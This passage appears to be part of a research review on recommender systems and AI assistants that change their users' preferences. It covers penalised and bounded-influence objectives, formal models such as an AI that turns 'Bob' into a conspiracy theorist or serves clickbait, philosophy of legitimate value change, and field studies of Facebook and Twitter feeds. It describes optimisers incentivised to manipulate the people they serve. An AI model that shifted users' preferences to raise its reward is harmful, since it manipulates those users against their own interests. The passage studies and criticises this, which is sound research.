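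Carroll and colleagues combine both candidates in one objective. They start with engagement and subtract ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences and ν₂ times the distance from natural ones. This expands to a weighted sum of the chosen items' value under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences. In their experiments they weight all three equally, so ν₁ and ν₂ are each one third.

### Where the recommenders drove people

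In the experiments, preferences and items are points on a circle, and engagement depends on the angle between them. Users' preferences start out clustered around 130°. Users expect future lists to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that suit what they expect to see. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory of chosen preferences.

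The researchers also made users choose more consistently in two parts of the circle, around 80° and, much more strongly, around 270°. A recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so it has an incentive to move people to 270°, even though they start far from it.

The long-horizon recommender, trained with γ = 0.99, moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender had the same effect, but much weaker. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards the opposite attractor.

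The table gives the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated users. In these runs, the researchers trained and scored the recommenders using the true rules of preference change.

| Recommender | Under actual preferences (engagement) | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
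| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement of the four, but its users ended up choosing items that would have had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. Its combined score was 35% worse than the myopic recommender's, which was 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon recommender's.

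The 40% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers scored the penalised recommender on the same sum they had trained it on. Its high score mainly shows that the training worked. Better evidence is that users' preferences stayed closer to both their initial and their natural preferences.

The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but the fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%. A company that already uses a myopic recommender would lose only about 8%, since its engagement would fall from 5.71 to 5.28. The penalised myopic recommender gained engagement, but the researchers consider its behaviour somewhat arbitrary because it optimises the penalised objective only one step at a time.

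The last row of the table also shows a risk of anchoring a recommender to users' initial preferences. The items chosen by the penalised long-horizon recommender were worth more under those preferences (6.21) than under users' actual ones (5.28), so it was still serving their earlier tastes after they had changed.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers trained the network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each and tested it on 2,500 more. They compared it with an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change, which is the best any forecast could do. The network predicted users' next preferences almost as well. It also reproduced the overall drift in preferences under a purely random recommender, though none of its training data came from one. It did somewhat worse at estimating how a particular user's preferences would have developed if a different recommender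 had served them from the start.

The errors were larger for recommenders that shift people's preferences a long way. The network estimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's combined score at 8.91, when the true score was 6.33. The researchers also trained a recommender entirely on simulated users generated by the network, as a company would probably have to do. The network estimated that recommender's score at 7.17 without the penalty, when the true score was 3.36, and at 15.15 with the penalty, when the true score was 15.52.

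The network still ranked both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones, so it could have helped a company choose between them. But it scored the unpenalised ones, which most needed flagging, too highly, and a company that approved anything scoring above 7 would have approved both. Their scores were probably too high because such recommenders push in one direction for many steps, which rarely happens in the training data.

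### What choices reveal about preferences

The method depends on the choice rule being roughly right. When the researchers gave the network a somewhat mistaken rule, its estimates stayed fairly accurate, but larger mistakes made them worse. A mistaken rule also made the network worse at predicting choices, which a company can check against real choices even though it can't check preferences. This check can miss mistakes, because different beliefs about someone's preferences can predict exactly the same choices.

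Real people probably don't all choose by the same rule. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) used the film ratings of 2,461 people to simulate two years of their viewing, month by month, with 14 choice rules and five recommendation algorithms. They compared the genres in the simulated choices with those of the films each person had actually rated. With any of the algorithms, no rule was the best fit for more than about a quarter of the users. Matching each person with their own best rule improved the average fit only slightly. Most of the 14 rules concern an item's popularity or its position in the list, so the results are not a direct test of Carroll and colleagues' rule, but they count against using any single rule for everyone.

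A more basic difficulty is that people often choose things they don't want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that tries to serve its users but observes only their engagement. In this model, users can have long sessions that do them very little good, and a series of changes can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. If someone watches more short videos each week and regrets it, a network trained on their choices will estimate a growing preference for short videos. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that what they call preferences explain momentary behaviour but don't capture long-term wants well.

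### The records and the random feed

The forecasts also need records from varied recommenders. In the experiments, half of the data came from a recommender that picked one of many kinds of list at random, and half from one that showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time. This gave the network plenty of evidence about random feeds, which the researchers used as their safe baseline.

A commercial platform's records are likely to be much narrower. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes how a recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a category rarely shows it to them, so they have few chances to correct the mistake. A network trained on those records would have little data on how that person responds to the category. The company could collect better data by showing some users more random lists, but this would make their experience somewhat worse.

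Even with good data, a random feed is only one possible stand-in for life without a recommender, and it depends on what is in the catalogue. In the experiments the catalogue contained every type of item equally, but on a real platform creators have reasons to upload whatever the current recommender promotes, so a random sample would still reflect some of its influence. The "natural" drift in the experiments also went towards an attractor that the researchers had placed at 80°, which is not inherently a better place for users to end up than 270°.

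Carroll and colleagues present the penalty as deliberately cautious and accept that it will count against some harmless recommenders. It would also count against some useful ones. The app that teaches a willing listener to like jazz would be penalised twice, because it moves them away from both their initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

### Capping influence

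Kanwal and Tran propose a limit instead of a penalty. Under a penalty, a recommender can still cause a large shift if the extra engagement is worth more than the penalty costs. Their *bounded influence* constraint rules out any policy that moves people too far from a baseline, however much reward it would earn. With θₜ for the user's preferences, π for the policy and π₀ for the baseline policy, the divergence at step t is

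Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where d is some measure of distance between the preferences expected under the two policies. A policy is acceptable only if the sum of Δ(t) over all steps stays within a budget B and no single Δ(t) exceeds a maximum δ.

A shift adds to the sum at every step it lasts, so lasting changes use more of the budget than brief ones. Over 100 steps, a shift of 0.1 that lasts for 90 of them uses 9 units, while one that wears off after five steps uses 0.5. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how quickly preferences move, but as written it restricts how far someone is from the baseline at any moment, so a recommender could use all of δ in one step. Limiting speed would require a cap on the change in Δ from one step to the next.

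Comparing expected preferences can also miss large shifts. Suppose a news recommender has an even chance of pushing a moderate reader to the far left or the far right. If preferences are positions on a line, the reader's expected position remains in the middle, and Δ is zero. Measuring the distance in each possible future and then averaging would detect the shift.

The proposal is more flexible about the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor for educational software. A designer could therefore compare the jazz app with a good music teacher. They also recognise that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. They leave open the budget, the distance measure and the choice of baseline. Anyone applying the constraint would also need to forecast preferences under both policies, which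 Carroll and colleagues' network is meant to do.

No published trial appears to have tested either proposal on real users. Carroll and colleagues used only simulations, designing the users and the recommender so that the incentive to shift preferences would show up, and Kanwal and Tran ran no experiment. A platform could start by forecasting what people will choose under a new recommender, then checking the forecast on a small group. Accurate forecasts would give some reason to trust the network's estimates of people's preferences, but the platform would still have no direct record of those preferences to check the estimates against.

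## A formal model of a person whose preferences change

A company that could forecast exactly how its recommender would change people would still have to decide which version of each person to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a mathematical model of that decision. They assume that the designer already knows every set of preferences a person could come to have and how each action would change them, so any remaining uncertainty about what the system should do can't be due to missing data.

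### Adding the person to the model

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The same reward function applies throughout.

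Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of user states the person could be in. Each one is a θ.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in user state θ would give to that step.

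The last part is a set of reward functions, one for each user state. A person in one state can therefore judge what happens to them in another, as when a sober person tells her friends what to do if she gets drunk.

The researchers define a reward function as whatever the best available method would learn about a person's wishes at the time. Such methods also pick up moods, false beliefs and mistakes. A method that assumes people choose well could infer that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose. The model therefore does not distinguish true changes of preference from other changes in θ.

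A designer might instead treat the user state as another fact about the world and keep a single reward function, which would then need a number for, say, a contented addict taking another dose. Using the number the addict would give is the obvious choice, but it already decides whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any way of scoring a person's whole history, by storing the history in the state and giving the total score as a reward at the end. The designer still has to choose which way of scoring to use.

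To define influence, the researchers compare the system's policy π with an inaction policy π₀, which does nothing at every step. The policy influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

which means that it alters the chances of some course their user state could take. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that maximises it does this.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

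In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Showing him a video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his ordinary self. The two versions of Bob give these rewards:

| | Left alone | Shown a video |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-minded Bob | −100 | +100 |

The rewards for being left alone come from a second example in the appendix, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

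Suppose the system maximises the sum of the rewards Bob gives at the time. Over one step, leaving him alone earns 10 and showing a video earns −100. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20. Showing two videos earns −100 from ordinary Bob and then +100 from the Bob who has seen the first one, a total of 0. Over three steps the totals are 30 and 100, so the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. (One of the appendix tables fits a reward of 0 for leaving ordinary Bob alone better than 10. Two steps would then be a tie, but influence would still win from three.)

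Ordinary Bob objects to the whole plan. He would score three videos at −300 and three steps of being left alone at +30. Conspiracy-minded Bob would score the same two outcomes at +300 and −300. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

Most people would side with ordinary Bob, but that judgment can't be derived from the numbers in the model. In the appendix example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana assigns the nudge a reward of −100. Once energised, she assigns nudges +100 and wants them even for times when she is tired. The states, actions and rewards match Bob's exactly, yet many people would side with the changed Diana. An objective that uses only this mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike,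 so anyone who sides with ordinary Bob and the changed Diana will think it gets one of them wrong.

### When influence pays

Carroll and colleagues prove that Bob's problem arises in a class of cases. The person has two possible user states and starts in the first. Only a particular action by the system can move them to the second, the change is permanent, and nothing is random. If the system could earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises the sum of moment-by-moment rewards will change the person.

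The system loses reward once, while changing the person, and gains from the change at every later step. If the change loses C in total and then adds g per step, the gains make up for the loss after C / g steps, however large C is. The proof relies on the model being finite. In a finite world without chance, a fixed policy eventually repeats a cycle, so it has a definite long-run average reward that doesn't depend on the steps before the cycle. There are also finitely many policies that don't influence the person, so over a long enough horizon, a policy that does can collect more reward than any of them.

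The theorem doesn't cover Bob because he recovers when left alone, but the arithmetic is similar. Over H steps, constant exposure earns 100(H − 1) − 100 and leaving him alone earns 10H, so exposure earns more once H is above about 2.2.

All these sums add one version's rewards to another's, as if both used the same scale. That assumption can lead to influence that no version of the person wants. In another of the paper's examples, a person in the first state gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, and in the second state gives 25 and 20. Both versions would rather be left alone. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. The system changes the person because the second version gives higher numbers to both options.

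### How the horizon matters

A longer horizon can strengthen or weaken a system's incentive to influence its user, though the theorem might seem to favour short horizons. Researchers had disagreed about this, and Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by separating three effects. A longer horizon makes slower kinds of influence possible and gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh the losses. It can also bring later losses into the calculation, which may make influence no longer worthwhile.

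Clickbait is an example of the last effect. In an invented version of the paper's example, a trusting reader gives a reward of 1 to an ordinary news story and 2 to clickbait. Clickbait permanently disillusions the reader, who then gives 0.25 to news and 0 to clickbait. A myopic system serves clickbait first because it considers only the immediate reward. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait yields a total reward of at most 4.25, while showing nine news stories and then clickbait yields 11.

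The best plan still ends with clickbait, because losing the reader's trust at the last step has no later effect in the plan. A system that plans each session to a fixed end therefore shows a trusting reader clickbait as the last item. If the system instead looks two steps ahead and makes a new plan after every story, it never reaches the last step of a plan and keeps serving news.

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked. They warn that the same change could also reward encouraging addictive use.

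An incentive to influence the person can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one constructed case, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9 in the third, and the reward falls by 1 each step after that. With a horizon of one step, the system can't change the person. With two to five steps it can, but it would get less reward than by leaving the person alone. Influence is the best policy for horizons of six to fifteen steps, but not for sixteen or more.

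A designer may also be wrong about a system's horizon. A recommender that chooses one item at a time can still pick each item to maximise predicted watching time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. If engineers keep retraining the predictor on what users do under the latest version, and its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges on the policy that a long-horizon system would learn. The population-based training that revealed hidden incentives in simulations produces long-term behaviour in a different way.

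### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Since no horizon removes every incentive, Carroll and colleagues then compare eight candidate objectives. They test them on Bob, on the news reader, and on a man called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Derek isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate it and rate every step as a poet −10.

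In the table, r(θ, t) is the reward that a person in user state θ would give to step t, and θ_H is their user state at the end. P₀ is a probability under the inaction policy. The last three columns describe the system's best policy when Bob starts as his ordinary self and, for real-time reward, the interaction lasts at least three steps. Where several policies tie, Carroll and colleagues list the least desirable.

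| Objective | What the system maximises | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ r(θₜ, t) | Shows videos | Leaves him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Σₜ r(θ_H, t) | Shows videos | Encourages him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Σₜ r(θ₀, t) | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) · r(θ, t) | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
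| Constrained | Σₜ r(θₜ, t), with influence ruled out | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | r(θₜ, t) for the present step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Σₜ r(θ*, t) for a chosen θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Pareto-efficient | Improvement on inaction by every r | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

*Real-time reward* scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks roughly follow this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. It protects Derek, who would complain throughout his career as a poet, but it does not protect Bob.

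*Final reward* scores every step by the preferences the person has at the end. This has some appeal, because people often understand an experience better afterwards. But influencing the person no longer lowers the system's reward, even at first. With Bob, one step is enough, because after a single video he looks back and gives it +100. With Derek, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, apparently so that he admires poets again when he does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chat models on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. The resemblance is loose and depends on simplifying assumptions about how raters' views change.

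*Initial reward* ignores every later version of the person, but it can still favour changing them. One failure is lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing him the videos, and to convert him back if he recovers. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because a locked-in Bob will ask for more of the same. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient endorses at the first session could reinforce unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would later have questioned.

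Derek's example shows that optimising initial reward can also push someone away from their initial preferences. The original Derek wants to be a poet, so the assistant makes him one, which turns him into a man who hates poetry. The assistant keeps encouraging him because only the original Derek's scores count. The best policy would be the same if the unhappy Derek gave −1,000 per step instead of −10.

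In a cooking game, real-time and initial reward lead a robot to obstruct its human partner in opposite ways. Doing a task makes the partner enjoy it more. Each finished dish takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who enjoys delivering onions can collect more reward than someone who enjoys delivering plates. If the partner likes delivering only plates, a robot trained on real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until the partner starts delivering onions. A robot trained on initial reward has an incentive to stop the partner from ever delivering an onion, even when doing so would improve the team's score, because the partner might come to like it.

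*Natural-shift reward* replaces the person's original preferences with those they would have developed without the system, and a designer would have to forecast these. It allows for ordinary growth but does not reward the system for improving on it. It also fails in Derek's case, because without the assistant he would have kept wanting to be a poet.

*Myopic reward* keeps ordinary Bob safe, but it leads to clickbait and gives up whatever useful things a system could do by planning.

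*Privileged reward* lets the designer name one user state as the right judge, which works if the designer chooses well. Some philosophers would choose the state a user would be in if fully informed and calm, but nobody can put a user into that state and ask. Even a good choice of judge doesn't guarantee that the user stays like the judge, as Derek's ambitious self shows.

The remaining two objectives restrict the system. The *constrained* objective maximises real-time reward but allows only policies under which the user state develops exactly as it would under inaction. In most of the paper's examples, only inaction itself satisfies this constraint.

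The *Pareto-efficient* objective is the researchers' own proposal for permitting good influence. Write EU_θ(π) for the total reward that a person in user state θ would expect to give policy π. The policy is acceptable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

so that every version of the person thinks it at least as good as having no system. Among acceptable policies, the system must choose one that no other acceptable policy improves on for some version without making it worse for another. This never requires comparing one version's numbers with another's.

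It works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor ended up in, but the cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all think that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore push Taylor towards either career. The objective doesn't favour either one, so an arbitrary tie-break could decide which career Taylor takes up.

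The objective is usually very cautious. It forbids nudging Diana, because tired Diana would rather be left alone. It also gives a veto to versions of the person who may never exist. Suppose the system could show Bob a video debunking conspiracies, which ordinary Bob would rate at +50 and conspiracy-minded Bob at −150. The objective rules the video out because conspiracy-minded Bob would rate being left alone higher, at −100, even though Bob might never become a conspiracy theorist.

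### What would make a change acceptable?

Each of these objectives includes some view of when a later self's preferences should count, a question that philosophers have discussed for decades. Derek's story comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Derek Parfit imagines that, when he was young, he wanted above all to be a poet. He wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it, and now he has lost the desire. If a rational person should give weight to desires they will have in the future, it is hard to say why they should give none to desires they had in the past.

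One answer Parfit considers is that the old desire rested on a judgement about what is worth doing, and someone who has since rejected that judgement has no reason to act on the desire. On this view, a change is acceptable if the person has changed their mind about what matters. But changing one's mind can also betray an ideal. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to let his older self revoke it. If the older man asks her to let him, she has good reason to feel bound by the promise. Alice made the same arrangement with her assistant when she asked it to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant talks her out of this, it has itself caused the change of mind that would release it from her original instruction.

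Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines where preferences come from. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*, one that adjusts to what is available without the person intending it. He contrasts it with deliberate character planning, in which people set out to change what they want. This suggests a test for the music app that never plays opera, which is to offer opera again. If a listener lost interest only because opera was unavailable, the interest may come back.

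But people acquire most of their tastes without planning to, such as a liking for the food they grew up with or the music their friends played. Someone who gradually stops wanting a career that illness has closed off may be better off for it, even if they never decided to stop. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that such preferences can be worth acting on if the person endorses them on reflection. Whether a preference is worth acting on then depends on a reflective judgement that an AI system might also have influenced.

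L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) focuses on changes that people can't evaluate in advance, such as becoming a parent or, hypothetically, a vampire. People learn what such an experience is like only by having it, and it may also change what they care about, so they can't compare life with and without it by imagining both beforehand. Paul suggests that a person can still choose rationally if they value finding out who they will become. This covers a user who knowingly asks for a new experience, but it offers little protection to one whom a system changes unasked.

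In a later paper (2019), Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Richard Pettigrew replied in 2022 that a manipulative nudge may itself produce that favourable judgement, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues require every version of a person to accept a policy, and describe this as a generalisation of Pettigrew's rule. The best objection to Pettigrew's rule comes from Paul's work. A person who can't know what parenthood is like may be unable to make an informed judgement beforehand, so requiring approval at both times could rule out changes they would have good reason to risk.

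In *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024), Nora Ammann focuses on the process by which a person's values change. She ties legitimacy to self-determination, which depends on how far the person takes an active part in the change and could slow, stop or redirect it. By this standard, a student who reaches a new view through argument differs from a viewer whom a feed has gradually worn down, even if both end up with the same opinions. However, a person's ability to resist is itself part of their user state, and a system may weaken it before anything else changes. Someone also has to decide how much control is enough, since nobody fully controls how a good teacher affects them.

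Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent the difference that Ammann describes. Its reward functions score actions and events in the world, not changes from one user state to another, so Bob can't tell the system that he would accept being persuaded by evidence but not by repetition. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can express preferences about how their preferences change.

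### Is doing nothing neutral?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, so designers will have to trade one fault off against the other. Their examples are enough to show that none of the eight can be trusted everywhere, since that takes only one counterexample per objective. The examples don't show how often the failures would occur, because each has only a few states and the researchers chose the rewards. The researchers also haven't ruled out a ninth objective that avoids both faults, although in preliminary work they tried standard rules for combining the welfare of different people and found no clear improvement.

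The comparison between Bob and Diana applies more broadly, to any objective that uses only the model's structure. The researchers acknowledge that the two cases match only because the model leaves out what distinguishes them. A fuller description might include that Diana signed up for a personal trainer, or that Bob's videos are false. A designer could then treat the cases differently, but would have to decide which facts matter. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against using one formula for every system, but a weaker one against choosing a rule for a single product whose purpose its users understand.

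The charge of excessive caution depends partly on the choice of inaction policy. In the clickbait example, the researchers treat ordinary news as "doing nothing" because they expect a site that ranks stories by upvotes to serve it by default, though they call this somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait instead, the two most cautious objectives would both keep that harmful default in place. The constrained objective would require the system to disillusion the reader on the same schedule as the default. The Pareto-efficient objective would rule out a switch to news, because a trusting reader prefers clickbait at every step.

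Inaction can also change people. Leaving a conspiracy-minded Bob alone returns him to his ordinary self, which he rates at −100. A companion chatbot that stopped replying to someone who relied on it would be doing nothing in the model's sense, but could affect that person more than any reply. Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution about influence where inaction is hardest to define. But caution usually means staying close to a baseline, and in these cases it is unclear what the baseline is.

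*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, rejects the idea that an AI system's basic task is to satisfy preferences, whether or not they change. It proposes instead that the people affected negotiate standards suited to the system's social role, such as that of an assistant. A role could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since encouraging exercise is part of a personal trainer's job. But people would still have to agree on the role of a general-purpose assistant or a video feed.

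Kanwal and Tran still use preferences, but divide them into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals to identity and values. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed and endorsed on reflection. Diana's wish to stay on the sofa when she is tired is a short-term want, while her wish to be fit may belong to a deeper layer. A designer who gives the deeper layer priority has chosen a privileged reward function, but has a reason for choosing it. That reason is weaker in Bob's case, because a belief in conspiracies can also become part of someone's identity.

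*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines the same question for moral judgements that change over time, where following the wrong version could do more harm than recommending the wrong film. It finds that methods that learn from people's choices are poor at working out how and why their moral preferences changed. Elster's and Ammann's tests both require this knowledge, so a system that records only choices would have trouble applying either.

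## Social media feeds retrained on their users' behaviour

Social media companies regularly retrain their recommenders on users' recent behaviour, which depends partly on what the previous version showed them. If seeing a certain kind of post makes people like it more, the new data will favour showing it more strongly, and the next version will show more of it. This feedback loop doesn't require planning, because each version only has to fit the latest behaviour. By contrast, the recommender that learned to polarise simulated readers gave up clicks early to get more later.

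### Interest that grows with exposure

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, modelled the loop for a common type of recommender. The researchers, from Harvard and Facebook, assumed that the system describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. Combining the two lists gives the item a score, s, which the system converts into a predicted chance that the user will like it:

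σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and higher scores give more. The system then picks items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be chosen. The probability of showing an item with score s is proportional to exp(βs). A larger β concentrates the feed on the user's apparent favourites.

The user's real chance of liking an item differs from the prediction, because exposure strengthens whatever leaning they have:

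real chance = σ(s) + c · a · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

Here c, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to what they see. The drift r(s) has the same sign as the score. It is strongest for moderate scores and weakens for extreme ones, since people with firm opinions change little. The factor a, which equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, keeps the result between 0 and 1.

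After each round, the system adjusts its numbers to reduce its prediction error. For two categories with no features in common, the average adjustment to each score is

new s = s + η · f · c · a · r(s)

where f is the category's share of the recommendations and η is the size of the adjustment.

In an invented example, a viewer slightly likes cooking videos (s = 0.5) and slightly dislikes football (s = −0.5), with c = 0.5, η = 1 and β = 2. Cooking gets 88% of the recommendations at first, so its score rises by 0.88 × 0.5 × 0.38 × 0.91, or about 0.15. Repeating the calculation gives the following.

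| Round | Cooking score | Football score | Cooking's share of the feed | Predicted chance of liking cooking | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | −0.50 | 88% | 62% | 79% |
| 1 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 91% | 66% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.81 | −0.54 | 94% | 69% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.55 | 95% | 72% | 85% |

The system keeps underestimating how much the viewer likes cooking, so each adjustment raises the cooking score. The football score falls slowly because the viewer sees hardly any football.

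Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, as long as the items vary in every feature the system uses, the user's list of numbers moves further from zero at every step. A user with no leanings at all stays at zero, but even a small leaning grows unless c is 0. In that case the predictions match the user's behaviour, so the average adjustment is zero.

The proof depends heavily on the drift rule, which makes the user's reactions more extreme than the system currently predicts, so its predictions never catch up. Growth also slows sharply. At a score of 3, where the predicted chance is already 95%, another round in the example would add only about 0.00002. In practice, the user would settle near one extreme.

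The researchers also simulated a catalogue in which a rare type of item stood for problematic content. Even when they cut its share from 1% to 0.1%, the recommender still showed it to users who leaned towards it. Ordinary items with similar features acted as a bridge. Making the system adjust more slowly weakened the loop, which suggests that a company could control the loop by changing how it retrains the system, as well as by removing content.

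### When interest settles

In an earlier model, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, separated what repeated exposure does to a person from what the recommender chooses to show. They call the first an echo chamber and the second a filter bubble. In their simplest version, a user sees one item repeatedly, and their interest in it changes by the rule

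next interest = (1 + k) × interest + b

Suppose interest starts at 1 and b is 1. If k is 0.5, interest rises to 2.5, 4.75 and about 8.1, and keeps growing. If k is −0.5, it rises to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2.

Interest settles at −b/k if k is between −2 and 0. If k is above 0, interest moves to an extreme, rising if it starts above −b/k and falling if it starts below. If k is below −2, interest swings back and forth more and more widely. A positive k describes someone who wants more of something the more they get, while a modestly negative k could describe someone who tires of a song they have heard too often.

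The recommender affects how quickly interest changes, because it controls how often the item comes up, but it isn't part of these conditions. Jiang and colleagues tested its effect in a simulation with 100 items, in which each click or missed click slightly changed the user's interest in the item shown. Better predictions made the problem worse, as recommenders given the user's exact interests drove those interests to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn them.

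Interests changed most slowly under random recommendations, but they still became extreme in the long run. This is evidence against treating a random feed as a neutral baseline, as Carroll and colleagues did when they estimated natural preference shifts. Adding a little randomness to a perfectly informed recommender sped up the change, because it exposed the user to items that could hook them faster, and only larger amounts slowed the change down.

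The remedy that worked best was to keep exploring at random while steadily adding new items, so that no item had to reappear forever. Social media feeds constantly receive new posts, but an "item" in this model can be a whole category, in which case another video on the same theme would not count as new.

Kalimeris and colleagues object that Jiang's model treats items as unrelated, whereas a real recommender uses someone's interest in one cooking video to predict that they may like others.

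Kalimeris and colleagues also report a live test on Facebook's video recommendations. They selected users for whom videos with borderline nudity made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For half of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks. Each group had about 37,000 users. The treated users saw progressively fewer borderline videos than the others, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2% overall.

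The widening gap is consistent with a feedback loop running in reverse, but lowering the scores would have reduced users' exposure to such videos even without such a loop. The researchers also did not measure whether users' taste for these videos had changed. The test is better evidence that a feed guided by its users' past clicks can reach a point where they engage less.

### What feeds show people

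Debates about feeds often fail to distinguish between what people saw, what they did, and what they came to prefer or believe. Field experiments find large effects on what people saw, but these effects alone provide little evidence about whether their preferences or beliefs changed.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter over two weeks in February 2023. Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown. The researchers compared these with the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed, and asked the user to rate them all.

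The ranked posts were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary). They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political posts. The comparison feed also reflected each user's choice of accounts, so that choice alone can't explain the difference. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* likewise found that the ranking amplified posts from far-left friends by about 22% for far-left participants, though it had only 51 such participants and the estimate was imprecise.

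The largest experiments come from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics around the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, a randomly chosen group on each platform saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked feed.

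According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Facebook users with a chronological feed saw 43% less uncivil content, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. A Tech Policy Press commentary points out that people chose their friends, pages and groups when ranking would filter the results. A chronological feed also removes any penalty on people who post constantly. It is therefore a practical baseline, but it doesn't show what people would see if ranking had never existed.

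A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that this didn't produce a matching rise in posts from the other side. Users mostly saw more posts from sources that leaned neither way.

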